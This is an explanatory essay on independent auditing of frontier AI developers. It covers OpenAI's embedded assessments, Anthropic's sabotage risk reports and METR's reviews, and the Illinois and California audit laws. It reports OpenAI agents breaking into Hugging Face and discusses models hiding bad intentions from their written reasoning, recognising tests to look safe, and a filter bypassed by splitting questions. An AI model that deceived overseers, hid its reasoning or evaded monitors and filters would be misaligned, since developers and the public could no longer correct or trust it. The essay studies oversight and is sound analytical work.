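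Too little testing time can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose three biologists can grade 450 answers a day between them, and the test has 300 problems. In four days they can grade 1,800 answers, or six attempts at each problem. In 20 days they can grade 9,000, or 30 attempts at each. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 26% chance of solving it at least once in six attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Another AI model could grade more answers, but the biologists would then need time to check its grading.

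Other evaluators have similar problems. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. He expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate the terms. He thinks only a legal requirement would change this.

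An evaluator offered four days can refuse, but then the public may get no outside assessment, or one from an evaluator who asks for less. SecureBio did the next best thing by narrowing its work and publishing the shortfall. Readers of that disclosure know to give a reassuring result less weight, which they might not do if they saw only a line in OpenAI's system card stating that an outside group tested the model.

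### What the auditor takes on trust

Even with enough time, an auditor usually has to trust some of what the developer tells her. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) based on how much she has to trust. At lower levels, she relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, she assumes less and examines more of the company. The table lists what she must still take on trust at each level.

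| Level | What the auditor examines | What she takes on trust | Can it be done now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system | Much of what the company tells her | Yes; it is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Less of the company's account, but still some of it | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The company's relevant systems, processes and risks | Little, though she can't fully rule out a serious deception | Not yet |
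| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough evidence to detect deception | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | Not yet |

Suppose the developer gives an auditor the logs of its filter tests. At AAL-1, she might have to trust that the logs are complete and that the model she is testing is the one customers will get. At AAL-2, she could compare the logs with interviews and with records of the developer's computer use. If those records show a large test in April that has no log, she has good reason to ask why the log is missing.

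She could still be wrong if someone had altered both sets of records. An AAL-4 audit would have to detect even that. Few people expect developers to forge records on such a scale, but a government relying on an audit to decide whether a rival country had kept an agreement would probably want to be sure they hadn't.

The levels are useful because an auditor can state one in a single line to tell readers roughly how much checking she did. But a level roughly averages different kinds of access. An auditor might have excellent access to the model and none to the staff, so she should still list what she took on trust. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds, for example because the developer has updated the model.

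### OpenAI's embedded assessors

By November 2025, OpenAI was inviting outsiders to test its models before release. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described these assessments as a way to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would carry out assessments with access to its internal systems. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying they would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

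| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems; will publish findings |
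| METR | Alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments; narrower than METR's own proposal for such work |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). They can also read selected internal tests, many transcripts from past training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and provides devices and desks.

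Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, though a developer could stretch the definition of a conflict of interest to exclude a known critic. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which is close to what ISO expects of auditors who meet obstacles. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

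Transluce controls what its report says, with two exceptions. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to the board committee.

The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter more than the redactions. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests missed deception in 1% of runs on a released model but in 10% of runs on an internal one. The board would learn both figures, but the public would learn only the 1% figure. Yet internal models are often newer and more capable, and a developer may use them to write its software or help train later models.

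According to thezvi, Apollo's terms allow it to publish what its staff hear from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions over lunch that her team skipped a monitoring check, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule keeps a careless remark from becoming a published finding, but Apollo may have to raise the matter with OpenAI, whose managers might then guess which engineer had talked.

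### "Employee-like access"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Many researchers said the November terms fell well short. Sydney Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers such conversations important because employees "tell you what you're missing". Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

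Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor and having the final say on much of what they investigate. Apollo's announcement, it reported, lets OpenAI withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property. METR had written in October that independent experiments would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

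OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and to share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Embedded evaluations have no standards of their own, as OpenAI says, but AEF-1 already covers outside evaluations in general. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot.

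The critics are right about the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. But the assessments may still be useful. An assessor judging OpenAI's deception tests has little use for the company's payroll or sales forecasts, but she does need to choose which tests to examine. If OpenAI selects twelve of its forty tests for her, she can judge those twelve but not how good the testing is overall, even with six more months in the building. If she can see the list of all forty and pick twelve at random, six weeks might be enough for a useful answer.

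By the end of November, thezvi had welcomed the programme, since nothing had forced OpenAI to go even this far, but had also said it fell short of Altman's commitment. Transluce expects to follow its pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but it has not settled the details with OpenAI. OpenAI's answers to Transluce's first requests for more access should show whether the pilot is a first step or the most that OpenAI will allow.

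### Six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

An audit planned in advance can test a model in new ways, but an investigation after an incident has to reconstruct what happened from the remaining records. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

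The reviewers had far more material than they could read. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one item a minute for eight hours a day, one person would need about 146 days to read 70,000 items. Three people could read about 8,600 in six days, roughly an eighth of the total, if they spent all of that time reading and none of it writing.

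The investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said the field lacked good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together, so more days on site would have solved only part of the problem.

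This matters more for some conclusions than for others. The investigators needed only enough messages showing agents coordinating the attack to establish that it happened, and a human could check each one. But to show that no agent had tried to warn anyone, they would have needed confidence about all 70,000 items, including those that only an AI had read. An investigator in this position could read a random sample of the items that the AI judged unimportant herself. Even if she found nothing important in 300 of them, the AI could still have missed something in about 1% of such items, or 600 out of 60,000.

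Investigators also can't examine evidence that nobody recorded. If a system doesn't log part of what its agents do, an outsider can at most notice the gap. And investigations follow incidents that people know about. California's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit against OpenAI in November that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. If the allegation is even roughly right, six days spent investigating one incident left a great deal unexamined.

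METR had tried another approach earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not there was a release or an incident. It wrote a private report for each developer and, in return for this access, let the developer approve which non-public information METR could disclose.

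Developers could agree on terms for investigating incidents before the next one happens. They could promise to preserve all logs as soon as they discover a breach, admit a named evaluator within a few days, and maintain that evaluator's access until they have finished or publicly explained why they couldn't. OpenAI had to improvise in July, and it deserves some credit for granting any access. But an evaluator who needs a new invitation every two days has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

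### More evidence and more familiarity

An embedded assessor can see what no outsider can, such as how a model behaved midway through training or whether someone ignored an alarm from the company's own monitoring. She can ask the person who wrote a test why it leaves out an obvious attack. She can also return the next day with a better question, which an evaluator testing the model remotely often can't do.

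The same arrangement brings her closer to the people she is checking. She eats with them and hears every day why the safeguards are harder to build than critics think. This makes the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe more likely, although nobody knows how large the effect is for AI assessors. A team that stays for six weeks is probably at less risk than one with a permanent desk.

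A sensible response is to have the on-site assessors gather the evidence and a colleague who has never worked there read it and draft the findings. If the material can't leave the building, she could read it in a secure room over two or three days without meeting the staff. The on-site assessors could also write down their provisional judgement of each test before discussing the test with the engineers who built it. An assessor who later changed "inadequate" to "adequate" would have to record the new evidence that changed her mind.

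Having several assessors also helps if they examine some of the same things. OpenAI has four, but they examine different subjects, so readers will have few chances to compare their judgements. Two of them could separately review the same ten tests at little extra cost.

Embedding evaluators in a company seems worth the added familiarity with its staff when a claim concerns training, internal use or monitoring, because the evidence exists only inside the company. Embedding is harder to justify for a claim about a released model. For example, if a developer claims that its filter blocks 98% of harmful questions, an evaluator with an ordinary account and permission to attack the filter can test that claim without meeting the people who built it.

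### How accountants report missing evidence

Financial auditors have long had to deal with missing evidence. International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705) sets out when they must depart from the usual clean opinion. They must decide whether they found a material error, meaning one large enough to influence readers' decisions, or couldn't get enough evidence to know whether there was one. They must also decide whether the problem is pervasive, which roughly means that it affects much of the accounts or is fundamental to understanding them.

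| | Confined to part of the accounts | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| **The accounts contain a material error** | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| **The auditor can't get enough evidence** | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor says the accounts are sound except for a specified matter. In an adverse opinion, she says they are not sound. In a disclaimer, she says she can't express an opinion and explains why.

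If managers restrict an auditor's access after she has accepted the work, she first asks them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, she tells the people who oversee the company, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. If she can't find one and the possible effects are pervasive, she should resign if that is legal and practicable, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. If managers propose such a restriction before she accepts, she should normally decline the job unless the law requires the audit.

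An AI auditor can borrow most of this, but should give a separate conclusion on each claim. A company's accounts form a single set of statements, but a developer may make separate claims about its test dates and its filter, and a gap in the evidence may affect only one of them.

Suppose the firm auditing the biology filter accepted the five days, and the developer then failed to supply one of the logs. The developer claims that it tested all five of this year's releases before release and that its filter blocks at least 95% of the attempts that attackers are likely to make. The firm could write:

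> The auditor asked for 20 working days, the logs of every test and private interviews with three engineers. The developer allowed five days and one interview, and supplied the final test logs for four of its five releases. It refused the other interviews on security grounds and gave no reason for withholding the fifth log. The auditor therefore reached only a qualified conclusion on testing before release. The developer tested four of the five models before releasing them, but the auditor could not determine whether it tested the fifth. The auditor reached no conclusion on whether the filter blocks 95% of likely attacks, because it did not have enough time or information. In 12 of 40 attempts, the auditor got past the filter by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. The developer considers this attack unrealistic, but the auditor disagrees because the attack required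 no special equipment and took less than an hour. At the developer's request, the auditor removed the wording of the attack from the public version of this report, which does not affect either finding. Both findings apply only to the versions examined in March, and the finding on the filter lapses if the developer changes the filter or the model behind it.

The firm reports the 12 successful attacks even though it reaches no conclusion on the filter. The attacks don't disprove the 95% claim, because nobody knows how many attackers would try splitting their questions, but a reader deciding whether to rely on the filter would want to know about them.

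A developer that expects to fail an audit might withhold evidence so that the auditor can't reach a conclusion. Listed companies have less to gain from this, since the US securities regulator generally doesn't accept accounts on which the auditor has disclaimed an opinion. AI developers face no comparable rule. The auditor can discourage withholding by insisting, before she signs the contract, on the right to publish what she asked for and what the developer refused. Customers and insurers can then treat any claim on which she reached no conclusion as untested, and set their prices or refuse business accordingly.

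## Using the developer's own tests in an outside audit

An auditor can't repeat every test, even if she gets every log she asks for. The developer in the example has put 500 harmful questions to its biology filter and 100 laboratory problems to its model, and a real developer runs far more tests. The auditor therefore has to decide which of the safety team's results to accept without redoing the tests.

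Financial auditors face a similar choice when a company's internal auditors have already checked part of its accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets out rules for this in *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). The rules don't bind AI auditors, but the procedure carries over fairly well. It starts from the principle that the outside auditor alone is responsible for her opinion, however much internal work she uses.

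### Judging the insiders before using their work

The outside auditor has to consider whether the internal team's position in the company supports its objectivity, whether the team is competent, and whether it works in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control. If the team falls short on any of these, she must not use its work.

The IAASB lists signs that an outside auditor can use to judge a company's internal audit team. The team is more likely to be objective if it reports to the board, has no operational duties and is free to tell the outside auditor what it found. Signs of competence include training, enough staff for the size of the company and knowledge of its industry. Signs of a disciplined method include written procedures and records of the work.

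The developer's internal audit function reports to the board but has no biologist, so an outside firm could use only its work on the test dates.

The safety team knows more about the filter than anyone, but it built the filter and reports to managers. According to the IAASB, people with operational duties ordinarily face threats to their objectivity that rule them out as internal auditors. That would normally exclude a safety team, which belongs to the first two lines of the three lines model. An outside auditor who followed ISA 610 strictly would treat the team's tests as one of the company's controls and check whether they work before relying on them.

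Safety teams do most of the testing inside AI companies, so under a strict reading, an AI auditor has very little internal audit work to use. She can still ask the same three questions about the safety team to decide how much of its testing to repeat. She should rely more on a skilled and well-organised team than on a careless one, but less than on an equally skilled team that didn't build what it tested.

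Under ISA 610, the outside auditor does more of the work herself when the work involves more judgement, when the risk of a serious error is higher, and when the internal team is less objective or less competent. She must always repeat some of the internal team's work, though not in every area. She can examine the same items as the team or similar items that it didn't examine. The IAASB considers repeating the work more persuasive than interviewing the team, watching it work or reading its papers.

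Where the law allows it, insiders can also work under the outside auditor's direction. The company must first agree in writing not to interfere, and the insiders may not make significant judgements or work on matters they have already reported on. For example, the internal auditor who knows hacking could run the outside firm's new questions through the filter. The firm would still have to choose the questions and check some of the results against the original records.

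### Three claims that need different checks

Suppose the developer makes three claims about its next model. The table suggests how an outside auditor could divide the work on each.

| The developer's claim | What she can accept after checking | What she should repeat | What she should do afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model solved 38 of 100 laboratory problems | The count | The grading of a random sample of saved answers, and some runs on the same model version | More attempts, with better tools, at problems the model failed |
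| The filter stops at least 95% of likely attacks | That the filter blocked 490 of the team's 500 questions | A random sample of the 500 | New attacks, which she writes before reading the team's list |
| The overall risk of releasing the model is low | Facts that records can confirm, such as who has access to the model | The tests and calculations that matter most to the argument | The conclusion |

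IAASB gives a similar example from accounting. If unpaid customer bills are a high-risk part of the accounts, an internal auditor helping the outside auditor may check how long each bill has been overdue. He may not judge whether the company has set aside enough money for bills that customers will never pay. Counting blocked questions resembles the first task, and deciding whether the questions were hard enough resembles the second. IAASB lists "evaluating the sufficiency of tests performed" among the judgements the outside auditor must make herself.

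An auditor should rely less on the developer's tests the more judgement they involve, partly because checking a sample tells her less. If she regrades 59 answers against a key and they all match, she has good reason to trust the grading of the rest. But agreeing with the safety team about whether three attacks are realistic tells her little about a fourth, which may raise a different question. Judgement also leaves more room for the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues describe. A conclusion about overall risk combines many smaller judgements, and each may lean slightly in the developer's favour.

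The safety team's judgement may be better than the auditor's, since the team may have spent a year on a question that she has three weeks to consider. The procedure therefore has her rely on the team's judgement least where she probably knows least. She should still take the team's view into account by asking for its reasoning in writing, working out which facts would change the answer and checking those facts. But she can't adopt the conclusion just because the team reached it, since her readers could have had the team's opinion without her.

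### How many results to repeat

If a share *p* of the safety team's results is wrong and the auditor repeats *n* results chosen at random, each has a probability of 1 − *p* of being correct. Her chance of including at least one wrong result is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of results that are wrong | Chance of meeting an error in 10 repeats | Chance in 59 repeats | Repeats needed for a 95% chance |
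|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 299 |

An auditor needs to repeat about 3/*p* tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong result, where *p* is the share of results that are wrong. The formula assumes a large pool of results, and in a small pool the chance is slightly higher. If 25 of 500 results are wrong, repeating 59 different tests gives about a 96% chance.

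An auditor who finds no error in 59 repeats can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the results are wrong, but she can't conclude that all of them are right. If five of the 500 are wrong, she will probably miss all five, and those may be the cases in which the filter let through usable instructions but the team recorded a block. She can improve her chances of finding such errors by dividing the pool by recorded result. The team recorded only 10 questions as getting through, so she can read all of those quickly and spend the rest of her time on the 490 recorded blocks, where a mistake would make the filter look more effective than it is.

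If the auditor finds an error, its cause matters more than its existence. A mistake in copying one result may affect nothing else, but a wrong entry in the answer key affects every attempt at that problem.

An outside auditor has to decide what counts as an error, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Two runs of the same 100 problems could score 38 and 31 by chance if the model solves many of the problems only some of the time. The auditor can regrade the saved answers to check the developer's grading, and run the model again to see whether the overall score is roughly stable. A different answer to one problem in the new run doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

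### Mistakes that repetition won't find

The arithmetic works only if every result has the same chance of selection. If the developer picks the 59 results, it could take them all from the 475 correct ones, which would leave the auditor no chance of finding an error. This can happen without dishonesty, because an engineer who wants to be helpful may send the tidiest logs, which probably come from tests that went well.

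The auditor should get a complete list of the developer's tests, including abandoned ones, before anyone knows which she will choose, and then draw the sample herself. She can use records of computer use to check whether the list is complete.

Sampling results in batches can also mislead the auditor. Suppose the team ran the 500 questions in 20 sessions of 25, and a fault in one session spoiled all 25 of its results. If the auditor checks three whole sessions chosen at random, she sees 75 results but has only a 15% chance of including the bad session. If she instead chose 75 individual results at random, she would have about a 98% chance of including at least one spoiled result.

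Increasing the sample size doesn't help when all the results share the same flawed set-up. Suppose the testing software cuts off every answer after 300 words, so the model never finishes the longer laboratory problems. The team's score of 38 is too low, but if the auditor reruns all 100 problems on the same software, she will get the same short answers and roughly the same score. To find the mistake, she would need to change the set-up, for example by running ten problems on her own software or asking a specialist to attempt them with the model's help.

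For the same reason, repeating the filter's 500 questions would never reveal the splitting attack. She may learn more from a little work on a different test than from several hundred exact repeats.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) on Claude Opus 4, which was then a few months old, together with reviews by its own staff and by METR. The report concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of "sabotage", meaning that the model would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) called the report a pilot because its safety policy did not yet require one for a model of this ability.

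Bowman and colleagues based their case on three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. They also examined nine ways sabotage might happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models. An outside auditor should rely least on conclusions like theirs, which depend heavily on judgement.

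The internal reviewers were Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. According to the report's lead author in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team had all the information that the report's writers had. It checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

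METR had less access than the internal team but much more than the public. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and written and spoken answers to questions. METR could also ask Apollo Research what Apollo had seen when testing an early version of the model.

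METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, one of which concerned the model's chain of thought. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of its written reasoning while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that it had put a negligible amount of such pressure on the model. It investigated only after METR asked for details, and found evidence in its own records that the amount may not have been negligible. The writers then revised parts of the report.

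METR checked other answers less thoroughly. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview when it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. If one in five informed employees could have contradicted an answer, METR would have had a 20% chance of reaching such a person by interviewing one at random, and an 89% chance by interviewing ten. The selection was not random, however, because Anthropic had asked for volunteers, although METR could also approach other staff.

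METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low, but disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. It thought that the model could in theory pursue bad goals almost instinctively, without writing anything revealing, and that Anthropic was too confident that the model's ability to recognise tests had not distorted the results. The second concern is an example of the shared set-up problem, because a reviewer who rereads transcripts of tests that the model recognised will see the same good behaviour as the developer did. METR still considered such hidden misbehaviour unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because of Opus 4's limited abilities.

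METR's review was closer to checking an argument than to repeating tests. It drew on METR's earlier measurements of how long a task Claude models could complete. METR also considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software on its own examples, but after consulting Anthropic's researchers, it concluded that the examples did not closely match what the software was meant to detect. That may well have been right, but a developer's advice is a weak reason to skip a test of its safeguards.

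METR received the internal team's draft early in its work, and both reviews relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had produced, so they are not two separate confirmations of the conclusion. Still, two groups with different employers found no reason to reject it, and both doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

The published reviews also assess a report that the reviewers had already helped to improve. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final one lists 3 and 9. This is partly what a good process should produce, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. But anyone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next report would want to know how good this one was before METR saw it.

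### The reviews of 2026

In March 2026, METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, received on 11 February and 3 March. In May it did the same for the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that deals with AI automating research. METR (2026) recommended that readers use its original review, which covers the text as Anthropic first supplied it.

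For the Opus 4.6 review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR questioned the strength of the reasoning in several places. Its main disagreement was again about Anthropic's behavioural tests, because it feared the model might recognise them as tests. According to the newsletter Savvymonk, METR broadly accepted that the risk was very low, but partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without an incident.

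That record is useful because it doesn't come from the developer's tests. But it can't help anyone decide whether to release a model in the first place, and weeks of ordinary use provide little evidence about a model that waits for a rare opportunity to misbehave.

By November, METR had looked further into Anthropic's own data, spending about 11 weeks analysing it and interviewing staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could present this, and its own researchers disagreed on some points. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up could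 help others go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Outside review of this kind is still mostly voluntary. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions.

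The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, can also require a public or private review. Anthropic gave it this power in April 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) says the Trust did not use the power for the August 2026 report and thinks it should next time.

When a review is compulsory, the Trust must approve the reviewers, who need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and knowledge of how such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors also may not be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at Anthropic. METR has disclosed close personal relationships between some of its assessors and AI company staff, so it might have to keep some of its people off such a review. The policy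 doesn't specifically mention reviewers who are applying for a job at Anthropic.

Reviewers see the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. They assess its information, reasoning and redactions, say where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

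Unlike ISA 610, Anthropic's policy doesn't require anyone to repeat a test. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions, but the policy gives reviewers no right to draw a random sample of results or run the model themselves. A reviewer could meet every term of the policy by reading the report closely and commenting on it. GovAI, a research organisation, welcomes the Risk Reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* but observes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. METR could fill this gap by using its new employee-like access to repeat some of Anthropic's tests.

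The timing of outside review is also weak. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers may receive it up to a week after that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their criticism may therefore arrive after the company has made its decision, though Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board's review. The policy also provides for a third party to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

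Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model is "highly capable". A model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, in a way that seems likely to speed up progress further. Anthropic must compare the current speed with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research.

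METR's November finding comes close to showing that this second condition is met, but does not settle it. METR believed that AI explained much of the speed-up, but it compared Anthropic with a year earlier, when AI may already have been helping. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy. Measuring the baseline and attributing the speed-up require a lot of judgement, so an outside reviewer should examine the underlying data instead of accepting Anthropic's answer. If the answer is that the condition is not met, the policy does not require an outside review of the rest of Anthropic's Risk Report unless the Trust asks for one.

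## Legal duties to be audited, and supervision of auditors

Anthropic can change its policy on outside review at any time, and it decides whether its models trigger a review that the policy requires. A law can take both choices away from a developer. After six companies signed the White House safety accord on 29 September 2026, NPR reported that no law required third-party evaluations. That was true of the laws in force, but Illinois had already enacted an audit duty that begins in 2028. Illinois will require an audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework, not a test of the model, so NPR's statement will remain partly true.

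### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the state's AI safety law, in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and the only one of the three to require an independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with their affiliates. A start-up with a very capable model but little revenue would not have to be audited.

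From 1 January 2028, such a developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each year it must also hire a third party to check whether it has complied with the Act's section on frameworks. Levi and colleagues describe this as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, but it covers only that section. The duty to report a serious safety incident to the state within 72 hours is in a different section. An auditor might therefore find that a developer had fully complied even if it had concealed an incident, unless the developer had promised in its framework to report incidents.

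The developer writes most of the audit criteria. Illinois requires it to describe how it decides that a model is dangerous but doesn't set the threshold, so a vague framework would leave the auditor little to check.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. On a literal reading, an accounting firm that once hired a biosecurity specialist for another job could qualify even if she doesn't work on this audit. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have standards by that name, which would help with planning the work and keeping records, but they don't cover how many attacks are enough to test a filter.

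Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the results. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. Shares would surely count, but lawyers could dispute whether a joint sales business like the one Accenture has with Anthropic does. Past jobs and friendships don't disqualify anyone, although the auditor has to name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts in the report. The developer chooses and pays the auditor and may keep the same one indefinitely, so the auditor is still under pressure to win next year's contract.

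The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or time with the model, so a careful auditor would put both in the contract. The Act also protects safety employees who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report it to an auditor. Other whistleblower laws may protect an employee who speaks to an auditor, but after the dismissals at OpenAI she would probably want legal advice first.

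Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety, and must describe and justify them. Even when the attorney general asks for the report, the Act provides for access "with redactions". As a result, the attorney general, who is the only official who can sue over a violation, may not see the passage that shows one unless she gets it by other legal means.

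A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimated that a fairly deep audit would cost $1 million or more, so the first penalty could be less than the cost of the audit. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

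In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 813* (2026) that the state had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, despite several attempts. An early version of SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, would have required a yearly audit, but the final version did not. Business groups had objected that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and had no standards for audit procedures or auditors' conduct. The committee took this to mean that lawmakers first had to decide who may audit and how.

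In September the governor signed two laws that do some of this. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems an organisation needs to comply with state law.

The independence rules in AB 1405 are more specific than those in Illinois:

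- An auditor may not take the job if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It may not evaluate anything it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the auditee.
- Individuals may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the auditee while they are working on the audit.
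- Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject matter as the auditee's employee must wait 12 months.

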